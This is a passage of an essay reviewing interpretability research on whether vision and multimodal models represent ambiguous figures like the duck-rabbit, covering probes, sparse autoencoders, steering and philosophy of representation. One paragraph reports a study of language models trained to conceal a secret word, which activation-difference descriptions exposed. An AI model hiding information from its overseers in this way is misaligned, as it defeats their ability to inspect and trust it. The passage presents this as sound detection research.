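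The network's completions also depended on distant parts of the picture. When the experimenters moved one dot in a symmetrical pattern, the dot the network filled in on the other side moved too. So filling a gap can reveal how a network organises a whole figure. But the change from arm to straight edge required new training, and the experiment doesn't show that any one version of the network could complete the same cross in both ways.

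### Choosing a match

An image encoder that can't draw can still be tested on matching, because an experimenter can compute which of several pictures it places nearest to the duck-rabbit. Takatsuki and colleagues have made pictures that suit this test. They generated 100 duck-rabbits and kept the 50 that reliably got answers like "duck" at one rotation and "rabbit" at another. For each of these they made a duck and a rabbit in the same style, so differences in style shouldn't decide the match.

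The outline could still explain a match. An ordinary duck in profile has a bill where the duck-rabbit has one, and an encoder might match the two without treating either as a duck. The choices should therefore include pictures that share few lines with the figure, such as a duck seen from behind and a rabbit curled up asleep. If the encoder still matches the figure to one kind of animal more often than the other across many such pictures, the outline is a much less likely explanation.

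An experimenter also has to decide what counts as a correct match. *Back To The Drawing Board* (2025) asked people to choose the photograph that best fitted an ambiguous sketch. In some cases, most people preferred the model's first choice to the sketch's official match. Neither animal is the correct answer for the duck-rabbit, so only the pattern of choices can count as evidence.

Matching can also test what a model draws. In *Drawing with Strangers* (2026), one network sketches an object and another has to pick it out from distractors. Two networks that train together might settle on marks no one else could read, so the researchers also pair networks from different groups. Training in larger populations made the sketches easier for unfamiliar networks to interpret. Networks with similar training may still share conventions that people don't, so people would be a stricter test.

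### Recognising what one can draw

Completing a figure as a duck would mean little if the model couldn't recognise ducks. Some earlier research compared one model's drawing with another's recognition, which can't show whether a single model recognises what it draws. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, used the same model for both. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise in steps, and it can also classify them. The experimenter adds random noise ε to a picture, has the model predict that noise from the noisy picture xₜ and each possible caption c, and chooses the caption that gives the smallest average error:

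ĉ = argmin over c of the average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, c)‖²

Three versions of Stable Diffusion drew pictures for captions such as "a parking meter left of a teddy bear". Human judges removed the pictures that didn't match their captions. Each version then had to choose the right caption for the remaining pictures from alternatives such as "right of" and "above". The versions did well on their own pictures and considerably worse on one another's. The newest version, SD3-m, put objects in the right positions in 113 of 400 drawings, compared with 6 for the oldest. But SD3-m scored lower than the earlier versions on existing tests of recognition, with 39% against their 43%.

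A model's success at matching its own pictures to captions is weak evidence that it recognises what they show. The method estimates which caption makes the picture most probable. Averaged over the pictures x that a model draws from a caption c, log p(x | c) − log p(x | c′) is never negative for any other caption c′. That holds even for a model that draws a teddy bear whenever the caption says "parking meter". Removing drawings that don't match their captions excludes such cases but leaves the model with some advantage on the rest. Pictures by other models are a better test, and the versions did worse on them.

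*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models that can both answer questions about pictures and generate pictures. The researchers wrote 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or by drawing. In one, the model is given a picture of three ducks and two other birds and has to swap the numbers, either in a sentence or by drawing two ducks and three other birds. The table shows how often three of the models were right. Its last column is the product of the first two percentages, which is how often we would expect a model to be right both ways if success in words and success in drawing were independent.

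| Model and type of question | Right in words | Right in a picture | Right in both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel, world knowledge | 88% | 59% | 52% | 52% |
| Bagel, following instructions | 59% | 76% | 46% | 45% |
| Show-o2, world knowledge | 86% | 56% | 49% | 48% |
| OmniGen2, world knowledge | 86% | 36% | 30% | 31% |

The last two columns are almost the same. For these models, a right answer in words barely helps predict whether the model can draw that answer. This is surprising, because some questions are presumably harder in both forms, and that alone should make the successes coincide. Mistakes by the automatic judge, which agreed with people 92% of the time, may hide a weak connection. But Wang and colleagues also found that teaching a model a new fact through words often had little effect on its pictures, and that teaching it through pictures often had little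 effect on its answers in words. One explanation, offered in *GIR-Bench* (2025), is that many such systems connect a capable language model to a separate image generator through a narrow interface.

When generating pictures, a model can also register differences that it misses when answering questions. Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *What Generation Knows*, took 2,084 pairs of pictures that differed in one small respect, such as an object's colour or position. In each of six models, they compared the activations of the part that generates pictures with those of the part that interprets them. The generating part reacted more strongly to the differences in all six models, even after they corrected for how much the pixels had changed. Giving the interpreting part access to this information from the generating part improved its answers on all five tests, by an average of 3.6 to 6 percentage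 points more than training on the same data without it.

*Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) reports training the image generator Nano Banana Pro on instructions for visual tasks, and argues that the results reveal an understanding the generator already had. The extra training makes this hard to judge, because it may have taught the generator to recognize things using information it had previously used only for drawing.

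A model's failure to draw a duck is weak evidence that it doesn't see one. Many people can recognise a horse but can't draw one, and ResNet-50 can't output pictures. Success is stronger evidence, but a VLM that leaves out the notch, adds wings and picks the picture of a duck may have produced the word "duck" first and worked from that. Changing the drawing by steering a feature wouldn't rule this out, since the feature might act through the word.

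Someone who had heard that the picture showed a duck but hadn't seen it would also draw wings, but she wouldn't know where to put them. The duck faces left, so its body belongs on the right, while the rabbit faces right and its body belongs on the left. If a model draws a winged body to the right of the head on one occasion, and a body with paws to the left of the same head on another, it must be using the lines of the figure as well as the word "duck" or "rabbit".

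## What can be read off internal activity

A vision model computes its activations before it produces a word or draws a line. Researchers can therefore look in the activations for a representation of a duck, without worrying that the model named the animal first and then drew what the name suggested. But activations are lists of numbers, and researchers have to find out how any of them relate to ducks.

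### Four ways to look for a duck

The most direct way is to train a probe. Given the activations h for each photograph, the researcher adjusts a list of weights w and a constant b until

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is close to 1 for photographs of ducks and close to 0 for photographs of other things. If p is also right for new photographs, the activations for ducks differ from those for the other things along the direction w. The result depends on what the other things were, because a probe trained on ducks and lorries may only have found a direction for animals. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes a kind of probe, the concept activation vector, that relates one kind to another. A researcher might train it on pictures of feathers and then measure how closely its direction lines up with the one for the label "duck".

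She can also pick a single unit and find the photographs that excite it most. Even if the top nine out of 50,000 all show ducks, photographs further down the list may show boats. An automated version, network dissection, compares the region where the unit is most active with regions that another program has labelled. As Räz points out, this method can find only concepts on the program's list. If the list contains "bird" but not "bill", a unit that responds to bills may be named "bird".

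The researcher can also synthesise an image that excites the unit instead of searching a collection for one. She starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation, much as in the search for metamers. If the result is full of flat orange bills, shapes like these are enough to excite the unit, even without a duck. An unrestricted search tends to produce patterns that people can't interpret, so researchers add restrictions that favour natural-looking pictures. Räz warns that these restrictions can introduce artefacts.

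With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), she doesn't have to choose a unit in advance. A common type computes

z = TopK(W₁(h − b)) and ĥ = W₂z + b,

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to bring ĥ close to h. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the researcher looks for a feature that is active on patches showing ducks and hardly anywhere else. If she finds one, a direction that helps to rewrite the activations briefly also tends to go with ducks in her photographs. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that training rewards only accurate rewriting, so the features would score just as well if nobody could make sense of them.

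In practice, people can make sense of many features. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues annotated by hand about 6,600 features from all the layers of three vision transformers. Early features mostly responded to colours and lines, and later ones to parts of objects and whole objects. One responded to the foreheads of many animals. In a blind comparison, the researchers and 16 non-experts both found features easier to interpret than single units. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than the rest, and some responded to things like the narrow space between two objects.

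### Information the model may not use

All four methods can succeed even if the model makes no use of what they find. The pixels of a photograph already contain all its information about ducks, so a powerful enough probe could learn to recognise ducks by itself, from activations that merely pass the pixels on. Its success would then reflect the probe's abilities rather than the model's. This is a reason to prefer simple probes, such as the weighted sum above.

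Even a weighted sum is surprisingly flexible. Each patch vector in LLaVA-1.5's encoder has 1,024 entries, so a probe that reads one such vector per picture has 1,025 adjustable numbers. Suppose a researcher labels 2,000 pictures "duck" or "rabbit" by tossing a coin. By a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, the chance that some setting of the probe gets all N labels right is

2^(1−N) × Σₖ C(N − 1, k), with k running from 0 to 1,024,

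unless the vectors happen to lie in some special arrangement. For N = 2,000 this is about 87%. A perfect score on the training pictures is therefore no evidence at all, and only new pictures count. On those, a probe trained on coin tosses will be right about half the time.

A more demanding control shuffles the labels among kinds of animal instead of among individual pictures. Mallards, hens and lop-eared rabbits might get the label A, while swans, teal and hares get B. A probe could learn this grouping and apply it to new pictures, because every new mallard is still an A. If the probe learns this grouping nearly as well as it learns "duck", the activations distinguish many kinds of animal but don't group the ducks together in any special way.

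Another control uses a network with the same architecture but random weights. It has learnt nothing about ducks, but its activations still depend on the colours in the picture. If a probe is right 90% of the time on the trained network and 85% on the random one, most of its success may come from cues such as the blue of the water.

A researcher can also build a reading tool from a model's own weights instead of training a probe, as Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) did in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*. The language model in a VLM contains attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the sequence to another. Feucht and colleagues identified the heads that four VLMs use to transcribe printed words in pictures, about a tenth of the total. When they forced these heads in one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to attend to a bird's wing instead of print, the model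 output "feathers". They then combined the heads' weights into one matrix, which turns any patch vector into probabilities for words.

In tests, the matrix generally gave the word for an object, such as a backpack, a much higher probability on photographs that contained the object than on random photographs that didn't. This difference was already present at the first layer of the language model, so the image encoder's output carries a good deal of information about kinds before the language model processes it. This bears on where in a VLM an image could come to count as a duck.

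Feucht and colleagues also tested how well the matrix locates objects, this time with randomly chosen heads as a control. The score was the area of overlap between the predicted region and the real object, divided by the total area the two cover. Selecting the heads made little difference in Qwen3-VL-8B, where the selected heads scored 0.19 and random heads 0.17. It made more of a difference in the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, where the scores were 0.25 and 0.16.

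Their comparison between photographs with and without an object was also not closely matched. A random photograph differs from one of a duck in many ways, such as lacking water. A picture showing both a mobile phone and a landline was a better contrast. The Chinese word for a mobile phone picked out only the mobile, and a word that mostly means a landline picked out only the landline.

The words that such tools produce also need careful interpretation. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step for choosing a word to activations from earlier layers. *LatentLens* (2026), which compares a patch with a large stock of phrases, describes one patch as "couch" where the logit lens gives "potato". The logit lens had apparently found a likely next word, as in "couch potato", rather than a word for what the patch shows.

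### What to call a feature

Even if a feature passes all these controls, the researcher still has to name it, which Räz considers a separate problem. His example is a network trained to classify scenes. It had no label for airplanes but developed a unit that responded to them, because airplanes help to identify airfields and hangars. Räz accepts such findings as evidence that networks learn relations between concepts. But saying that the network has learned the concept "airplane" takes human interpretation, because the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane.

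Räz compares this to a puzzle from W. V. Quine. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, but cannot tell from these occasions whether the word means a rabbit or a collection of connected rabbit parts. The shiny tube is an easier case because a researcher can show the network a picture of a shiny tube with bars that is not an airplane, whereas nobody can photograph a live rabbit without its connected parts.

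Researchers can settle many of the easier cases with closely matched pictures. The numbers below are invented and describe a feature that a researcher has provisionally named "duck".

| Picture | Activation |
|---|---|
| A duck on a pond | 8.0 |
| The same pond without the duck | 0.2 |
| The same duck in a car park | 7.8 |
| A pigeon on the pond | 0.5 |
| A goose on the pond | 7.1 |
| The duck with its bill tucked under its wing | 0.6 |
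| The bill alone | 7.5 |

The second and third pictures rule out "pond". The pigeon rules out "bird", and the goose shows that "duck" is too narrow. The last two pictures suggest that "bill" is a better name. But the feature might respond to any flat orange shape with a rounded end, so the researcher should also try an orange shoehorn. She can keep testing alternatives for as long as she can think of pictures, which is why Räz recommends synthetic images and a combination of methods. But she can't separate properties that occur together in every possible picture. She also can't tell from the numbers whether the feature is misclassifying the goose or correctly detecting its bill, because that depends on what the model does with the feature.

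Sometimes no ordinary word describes what a feature responds to. Kim and colleagues found a feature that responds to an L-shaped corner when the corner lines up with the grid of patches, but not when it is split across several patches. Someone who looked only at the images that activate the feature most might reasonably call it a "corner" feature, but moving the picture by a few pixels would show that the name was wrong.

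Researchers usually check a feature's name by how well it predicts where the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld object that this check can't distinguish a name that captures what the feature does from one that captures something correlated with it, and that the second kind of name may fail on new data. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's overview, gives an example from language models, in which a feature that researchers thought meant "God" could turn out to be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

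The features available to name also depend on the SAE. According to Williams and colleagues, the settings researchers choose affect how many features they get and how fine-grained those features are, and there is no principled way to decide which set is right. A small SAE might have one feature for ducks where a larger one has separate features for mallards, ducklings and bills. Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be a single correct set, since different sets may suit different purposes. If so, failing to find a duck feature with one SAE is weak evidence that the model has no representation of ducks.

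Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, is more sceptical that single units represent concepts. For Freiesleben, part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Units with names like "wheel" often correlate only weakly with the concept and don't play its role. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts (those that at least one person uses and can communicate about) and some non-human ones, but don't store either in single units. The non-human concepts may include certain textures that help to predict a label but mean nothing to people.

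Freiesleben counts Räz among those who find the evidence for single units compelling, but Räz writes that networks also spread concepts over many units and even several layers, so the two disagree less than it seems. Freiesleben's conditions allow a part to be a combination of units, so an SAE feature could meet them. But the evidence so far bears only on the first condition, because testing the second requires changing the activations.

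### Asking people what features respond to

If networks do learn non-human concepts, people should find some features hard to describe. Psychologists have tested this by showing participants the images that excite a unit most and least, and asking which of two new images would also excite it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. They replaced the images that excite the unit most with ones ranked in the middle, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but 62 participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, and 46 were right 53.6% of the time for a vision transformer. Apparently, they could still use the images that excite the unit least to rule out a wrong answer.

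This control reverses an earlier ranking. ResNet-50 had scored 83% on the test and the transformer 80%, so ResNet-50 looked easier to interpret. But ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its baseline, while the transformer scored about 26 points above its own.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two new tasks that gave participants no wrong answer to rule out. Each participant saw a synthesised image that activates an SAE feature, and nine photographs with heat maps showing where the feature is active. In one task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to score how well each description fitted the parts of the photographs where the feature was active, and a language model to score how similar different people's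 descriptions were. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Encoder | Clicking (chance is 50) | Fit of description (chance is 0.19) | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
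| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are foundation models, which learn from large collections of images without fixed labels. All four did worse than the ViT-B of the same size on the first three measures. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it was the model on which they did worst at clicking and agreed least. A researcher's feeling that a feature obviously means "duck" is therefore weak evidence of what the feature means.

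Features were easier to interpret when they were active in a small part of the image than when they covered, for example, a duck, the reeds and half the pond. Colin and colleagues suggest that some of foundation models' ability may come from features that people can't readily understand, which would fit Freiesleben's non-human concepts. However, the researchers used photographs from ImageNet and chose the features that mattered most for predicting ImageNet's labels, which probably favoured the encoders that had learnt from labels.

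Six models are too few to support their further conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs. Across the six, the correlation between the fit of descriptions and performance at dividing images into regions was large (−0.77) but not statistically significant.

The clicking task has an advantage over asking for names, because someone who thinks a feature means "duck" may click on the middle of the duck's body and get a low score if the feature is active only at the bill. Good scores on both tasks show that people can tell what goes with a feature in photographs, but not that the network treats it as people do.

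### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers have also begun to train models to describe activations in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced one such tool for language models. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only the description and computes an activation ĥ. Training rewards both for making ĥ close to h, and the score is

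1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always answering with the average. For three Claude models, the scores were between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet. Before the model had written the second line, the verbaliser's text mentioned a plan to end it with "rabbit". Anthropic also reports that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. A reader can check details like that against the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool also writes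 hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so it takes too much computation to be practical for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

Šekrst and Geld think the score itself is the problem. A description can identify an activation without being correct about what the activation does. "The photograph on page nine of the album" identifies a photograph but leaves out that it shows a duck. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result of this kind by Slava Chalnev, who developed the same idea independently. His tool's descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better.

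*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a control experiment that supports the objection. Before the main training, the two parts normally learn from guesses that Claude has written about what a model might be processing. The experimenters instead asked Claude for false guesses and trained the tool on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. This version scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version. Only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal version. One likely reason for the similar scores is that nearly all of Claude's false guesses still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may be enough to reconstruct much of the activation. Anthropic's larger tool makes plausible claims more often, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of those about details judged plausible.

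A verbaliser may be more informative when it describes the difference between two activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied language models that had learnt to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original models' activations from those of the models concealing the word. For most of these models, the description of the difference revealed the word. A researcher could also compare a VLM's activations for the duck-rabbit after the questions "Where is the duck's bill?" and "Where are the rabbit's ears?" The description might mention a duck and a rabbit only because the questions do, so she should also ask both questions about a picture of a teapot.

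## What changing internal activity can show

The fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, becomes active when people look at faces. This alone doesn't show that people use the activity to recognise faces, but *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) cites stronger evidence. People with damage to this region have trouble recognising faces but keep other visual abilities, and electrically stimulating it makes people see something like a face. Researchers can intervene on a model in similar ways, but far more precisely. They can remove information about ducks from its activations, or insert it while the model processes a picture of a goose, and check how its answer changes.

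### A test in three parts

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions that philosophers widely place on representation and worked out how to test each of them in a neural network. The activity must carry information about a property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding wrote about language models but meant the test to apply to neural networks more widely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate the conditions formally. Applied to ducks, their version comes to this:

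| Condition | What the researcher does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Trains a probe on the activations | The probe recognises ducks in new pictures |
| Use | Removes the information about ducks | The model gets worse at naming ducks |
| Misrepresentation | Inserts the information into the activations for a goose | The model becomes more likely to call the goose a duck |

A probe alone can't show use, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also notes.

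Suppose a probe reads the activations h by computing w · h, where a high value means "duck", a low one means "not a duck" and zero means that the probe can't tell. A researcher can set this reading to any value t by replacing h with

h′ = h + ((t − w · h) / ‖w‖²) w.

If w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), the reading is 10. Setting t to 0 gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6), and the probe's reading no longer indicates whether the picture shows a duck. Setting t high would instead insert "duck" into the activations for a goose.

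This removes only the information that one probe uses, and the model's later layers may get the same information from another direction. Harding therefore requires the change to reduce the information available to every probe that could plausibly resemble what the later layers do. In practice, researchers can train several probes and check each one. The change should also leave other properties nearly as they were. If it also disturbs the information about colour, the model's answer may get worse for that reason, and not because the model lost information about ducks. Harding suggests comparing the side effects with those of a random change of the same size.

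The answer must also get worse in the expected way. Harding discusses a model that has to continue the phrase "the man with the children". Removing the information about whether the subject is singular should make "is" and "are" about equally likely. If the model switched from "is" to "was", its score might fall, but it would still be treating the subject as singular. Similarly, if a VLM answered "Ente", the German for duck, after the information about the animal was removed, that would be a bad answer to an English question, but the model would still be identifying the animal as a duck.

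Harding tests misrepresentation differently from Ayonrinde and Jaburi. Harding starts with a mistake that the model makes without intervention, such as calling a goose a duck, then moves the activations towards the true label and checks whether the answer improves. If it does, that is evidence that the original activity caused this particular mistake, whereas inserting "duck" into the activations shows only that such activity can cause one.

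Some philosophers would drop the condition that misrepresentation must be possible. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation needn't include it, because representation and misrepresentation don't by themselves explain a system's successes and failures. The paper also objects that tying representation to one task makes claims about representation less general. But it is hard to say *what* the activity represents without allowing for error.

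### Duck, or duck or decoy?

Suppose some activity in a model passes all three tests for "duck", but wooden decoys also produce it, and the model calls them ducks. The activity could mean "duck", in which case the model is wrong about decoys, or it could mean "duck or decoy", in which case the model is right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, as Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. If activity means whatever produces it, then anything that seems to produce it by mistake is part of its meaning, and it can never be wrong.

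A model that calls driftwood a crocodile does not see the wood as a crocodile if its internal state means "crocodile or wood of that shape". It has only sorted the wood, correctly, into a category that includes both.

One answer appeals to the state's *causal role*. If the state leads the model to predict that the thing in the picture can fly and lay eggs, the model is treating it as a duck, because those predictions make no sense for a decoy. This answer works better for a VLM than for a classifier, whose "duck" state may lead only to the label "duck". One objection is that the state also responds to decoys, so an accurate description of its causal role would have to include them.

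Another answer appeals to a state's *function*, or what it is for. Baker and colleagues discuss people who see faces in electric outlets. If the relevant task is to identify other humans, producing the same activity for an outlet as for a face is an error. But somebody has to choose the task. Detecting a duck decoy would be a mistake in a wildlife survey but correct for a shop counting its duck-shaped stock, even if both used models with identical weights. It would be odd for the meaning of a model's internal states to depend on who uses it.

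*Training history* could determine the state's function without reference to the buyer. According to Landau and Keren, Ruth Millikan and others derived a mental state's function from the evolutionary history that shaped it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows learning, as well as natural selection, to determine function. If a classifier's training set labelled live birds "duck" and wooden ones "decoy", training strengthened the "duck" state because it tracked live birds, so the classifier makes a mistake when a decoy activates that state.

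The standard objection is Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact duplicate of a human being that a bolt of lightning creates by accident. He would behave just like the original, but he has no history to give his mental states their meaning. A network would also lack that history if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained duck classifier. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they could acquire it as he learnt from feedback. A network whose weights never changed again might never acquire settled content.

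Swampman is not much of a practical worry, because people build classifiers deliberately. For a classifier trained on carefully labelled pictures, history gives a fairly definite answer, which anyone can check by looking at the labels. History is less helpful for a model trained on web captions, because some people will have captioned pictures of decoys "duck". Harding adds that current language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count too. For models like these, researchers usually have to name the task they have in mind.

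### From a single state to an algorithm

Harding's test deals with one property at a time. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain how to test a description of several steps at once. In *causal abstraction*, a researcher compares a network with a simpler algorithm and checks whether matching changes to the two have matching effects.

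Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of symbols and has to decide whether the relation within one pair, same or different, matches the relation within the other. Two diamonds and two smiling faces match, because both pairs are the same. A diamond with a square and two smiling faces don't. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

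- B₁ is 1 if the symbols in the first pair are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if the symbols in the second pair are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂, and "no" otherwise.

To find out whether a network works this way, the researcher proposes that some part of its activations corresponds to B₂. She copies that part from a run in which the second pair was the same into a run in which it was different. The answer should flip. If she copies it from a run with another pair of different symbols, the answer should stay as it was, even though the symbols have changed. In general, she should get the same result whether she intervenes on the network and translates its final state into the algorithm's terms, or translates the intervention first and carries it out on the algorithm:

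τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the network, H the algorithm and i the intervention, τ translates states and ω translates interventions. In earlier experiments on a trained network, Geiger and others found no sets of units that corresponded to B₁ and B₂. They did find suitable parts after rotating the space of activations, which amounts to looking along directions instead of at units.

In causal abstraction, a researcher matches a model's internal states to the variables of a proposed algorithm. For a vision model, the algorithm might have one variable for the kind of animal and another for the number of animals. If the model is shown two ducks and the researcher changes the state for the kind of animal from duck to rabbit, the model should answer "two rabbits". If it answers "a rabbit", the change also affected the number. Causal abstraction therefore tests whether a state relates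 to the model's other states as the algorithm requires, as well as whether it affects the answer.

Changing internal activity doesn't remove the disjunction problem. Suppose the network follows an algorithm except for one pair of different symbols, which it treats as the same. We could say that it misrepresents this pair, or that it follows, without any mistake, a more complicated algorithm with the exception built in. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might still prefer the simpler algorithm because it may predict the network's behaviour better in general, or because the larger system may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it. A VLM that first called a decoy a duck, then detected the string tied to it and took the answer back, would give us a reason of the second kind.

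The method may also succeed too easily. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others. Roughly, if a network solves a task, is large enough and has layers that lose little information, then for any algorithm that solves the task, some translation makes the network count as implementing it. These translations may be absurdly complicated, and Sutter and others had great difficulty finding them in practice. Many researchers allow only simple translations, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues instead accept that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but think a good explanation must also predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child really compares relations, she should cope when arrows replace the faces. Likewise, someone who has used photographs to locate a "duck" state should check that inserting it has the same effect when the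 pictures are woodcuts.

### Faces and dogs made of text

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports experiments on drawings that language models receive as text. Some are made of typed characters, such as "@" for an eye. Others are in SVG, a code that describes a picture as a list of shapes. One line might specify the size and position of a black circle. The researchers removed all comments that might have identified what the drawings showed. They describe the results as preliminary, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

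Researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find a feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that was active on the eyes of a smiling face, in both ASCII art and SVG, and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. An "@" on its own didn't activate it, because the model first had to receive the top of a head or, in SVG, a circle for the face. The activity disappeared when the researchers moved the lines for the eyes above the rest of the drawing.

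The researchers found similar features for parts of a dog in a more advanced model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A "mouth" feature was most active on the curve that formed the dog's mouth. When they moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the lines for the eyes, the feature was most active on the dog's collar, a rounded red rectangle. In a dog drawn by a person, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose features were active until the researchers moved the nose code after the eye code.

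They gave the model the code for a smiling face and asked it for a simple drawing in a similar style. Without steering, it drew another smile. When they steered against a feature they call "say smile", it drew a frown, and at about half that strength it drew a straight mouth. Steering towards "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

Under Harding's conditions, the "eye" feature seems to carry information about eyes, because it responds to very different descriptions of eyes and depends on the surrounding face. But the evidence comes from a handful of drawings, with no count of how often the feature responds correctly.

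There is less evidence that the model uses the "eye" and "mouth" features. The "say smile" feature clearly affects what the model draws, but the researchers call it a motor feature, one that makes a particular word more likely to come next. They report that motor features worked better for steering than perceptual features, which respond to a concept in the input. The steering results therefore give little evidence about whether the model uses "eye" and "mouth". A more direct test would be to remove the "eye" feature and ask the model how many eyes the face has.

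The disjunction problem applies to the collar too, although this looks like misrepresentation. The feature may mean "mouth", "rounded red shape soon after some eyes", or "probably a mouth, judging by the drawing so far". On the last reading, its response to the collar would be a reasonable guess. The researchers wonder whether the collar's shape or position is responsible. Harding proposes correcting the state, which here would mean suppressing the feature on the collar and checking whether the model describes the dog more accurately.

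The frown isn't an example of misrepresentation either, because a model can draw a frown without mistaking the original smile for one, just as a person can look at a smiling face and draw a sad one. If steering also made the model describe the *original* face as sad, that would be better evidence that it saw the drawing differently.

In these experiments, the models all received code rather than pixels. They were somewhat like Wittgenstein's engineer, who works out from a blueprint which line is which edge. The results show that a model can treat the same line of code as an eye in one context and not in another. This is relevant to seeing-as, but changing the context also changes the input, and the experiments did not test image encoders.

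### Steering an image encoder

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many of an encoder's features can be steered reliably. They trained SAEs on a small version of CLIP, set one feature at a time to a high value, and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed for 5,000 words. A feature's score was the squared change in each word's probability, averaged over the pictures and summed over the words. They counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.1. A feature that moves nearly all the probability to n words in equal shares scores about 1/n, so a steerable feature had to concentrate the probability on roughly fewer than ten words.

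In CLIP's deeper layers, 10–15% of features were steerable. In a sample of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 were steerable, and about 100 of those moved all the probability to one word. The "dragon" feature did this, while the "apache" feature spread the probability over "aircraft", "aviation", "rescue" and other words related to helicopters. Single units were steerable about as often, but there are far fewer of them. When a quarter of the units and a quarter of the features were sampled, steering the units could reach about 50 of the 5,000 words, and steering the features could reach about 550.

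The other features may still be useful, since, as Joseph and colleagues point out, they might work only in combination, or the vocabulary might lack a word for what they do. A high score doesn't establish much about ordinary pictures, because the researchers raised the features until further increases had no effect, possibly far beyond any value a photograph would produce. The score also doesn't depend on whether the words are related, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promoted "duck" and "mallard".

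Joseph and colleagues also suppressed features to correct mistakes, which is closer to what Harding proposes. CLIP is easily misled by writing, and may label a picture of something else "tiger" if the word "tiger" is written on it. They found features that were more active when a picture contained writing and set them to zero. They did the same with features for blond hair when testing how well CLIP sorted faces by gender, and with features for land and water backgrounds when testing how well it told land birds from water birds. For faces and birds, the table gives CLIP's accuracy on the group of pictures where it did worst.

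| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading writing, first set | 66% | 72% |
| Misleading writing, second set | 63% | 67% |
| Misleading writing, third set | 54% | 79% |
| Faces, worst group | 77.8% | 81.1% |
| Birds, worst group | 22.4% | 24.6% |

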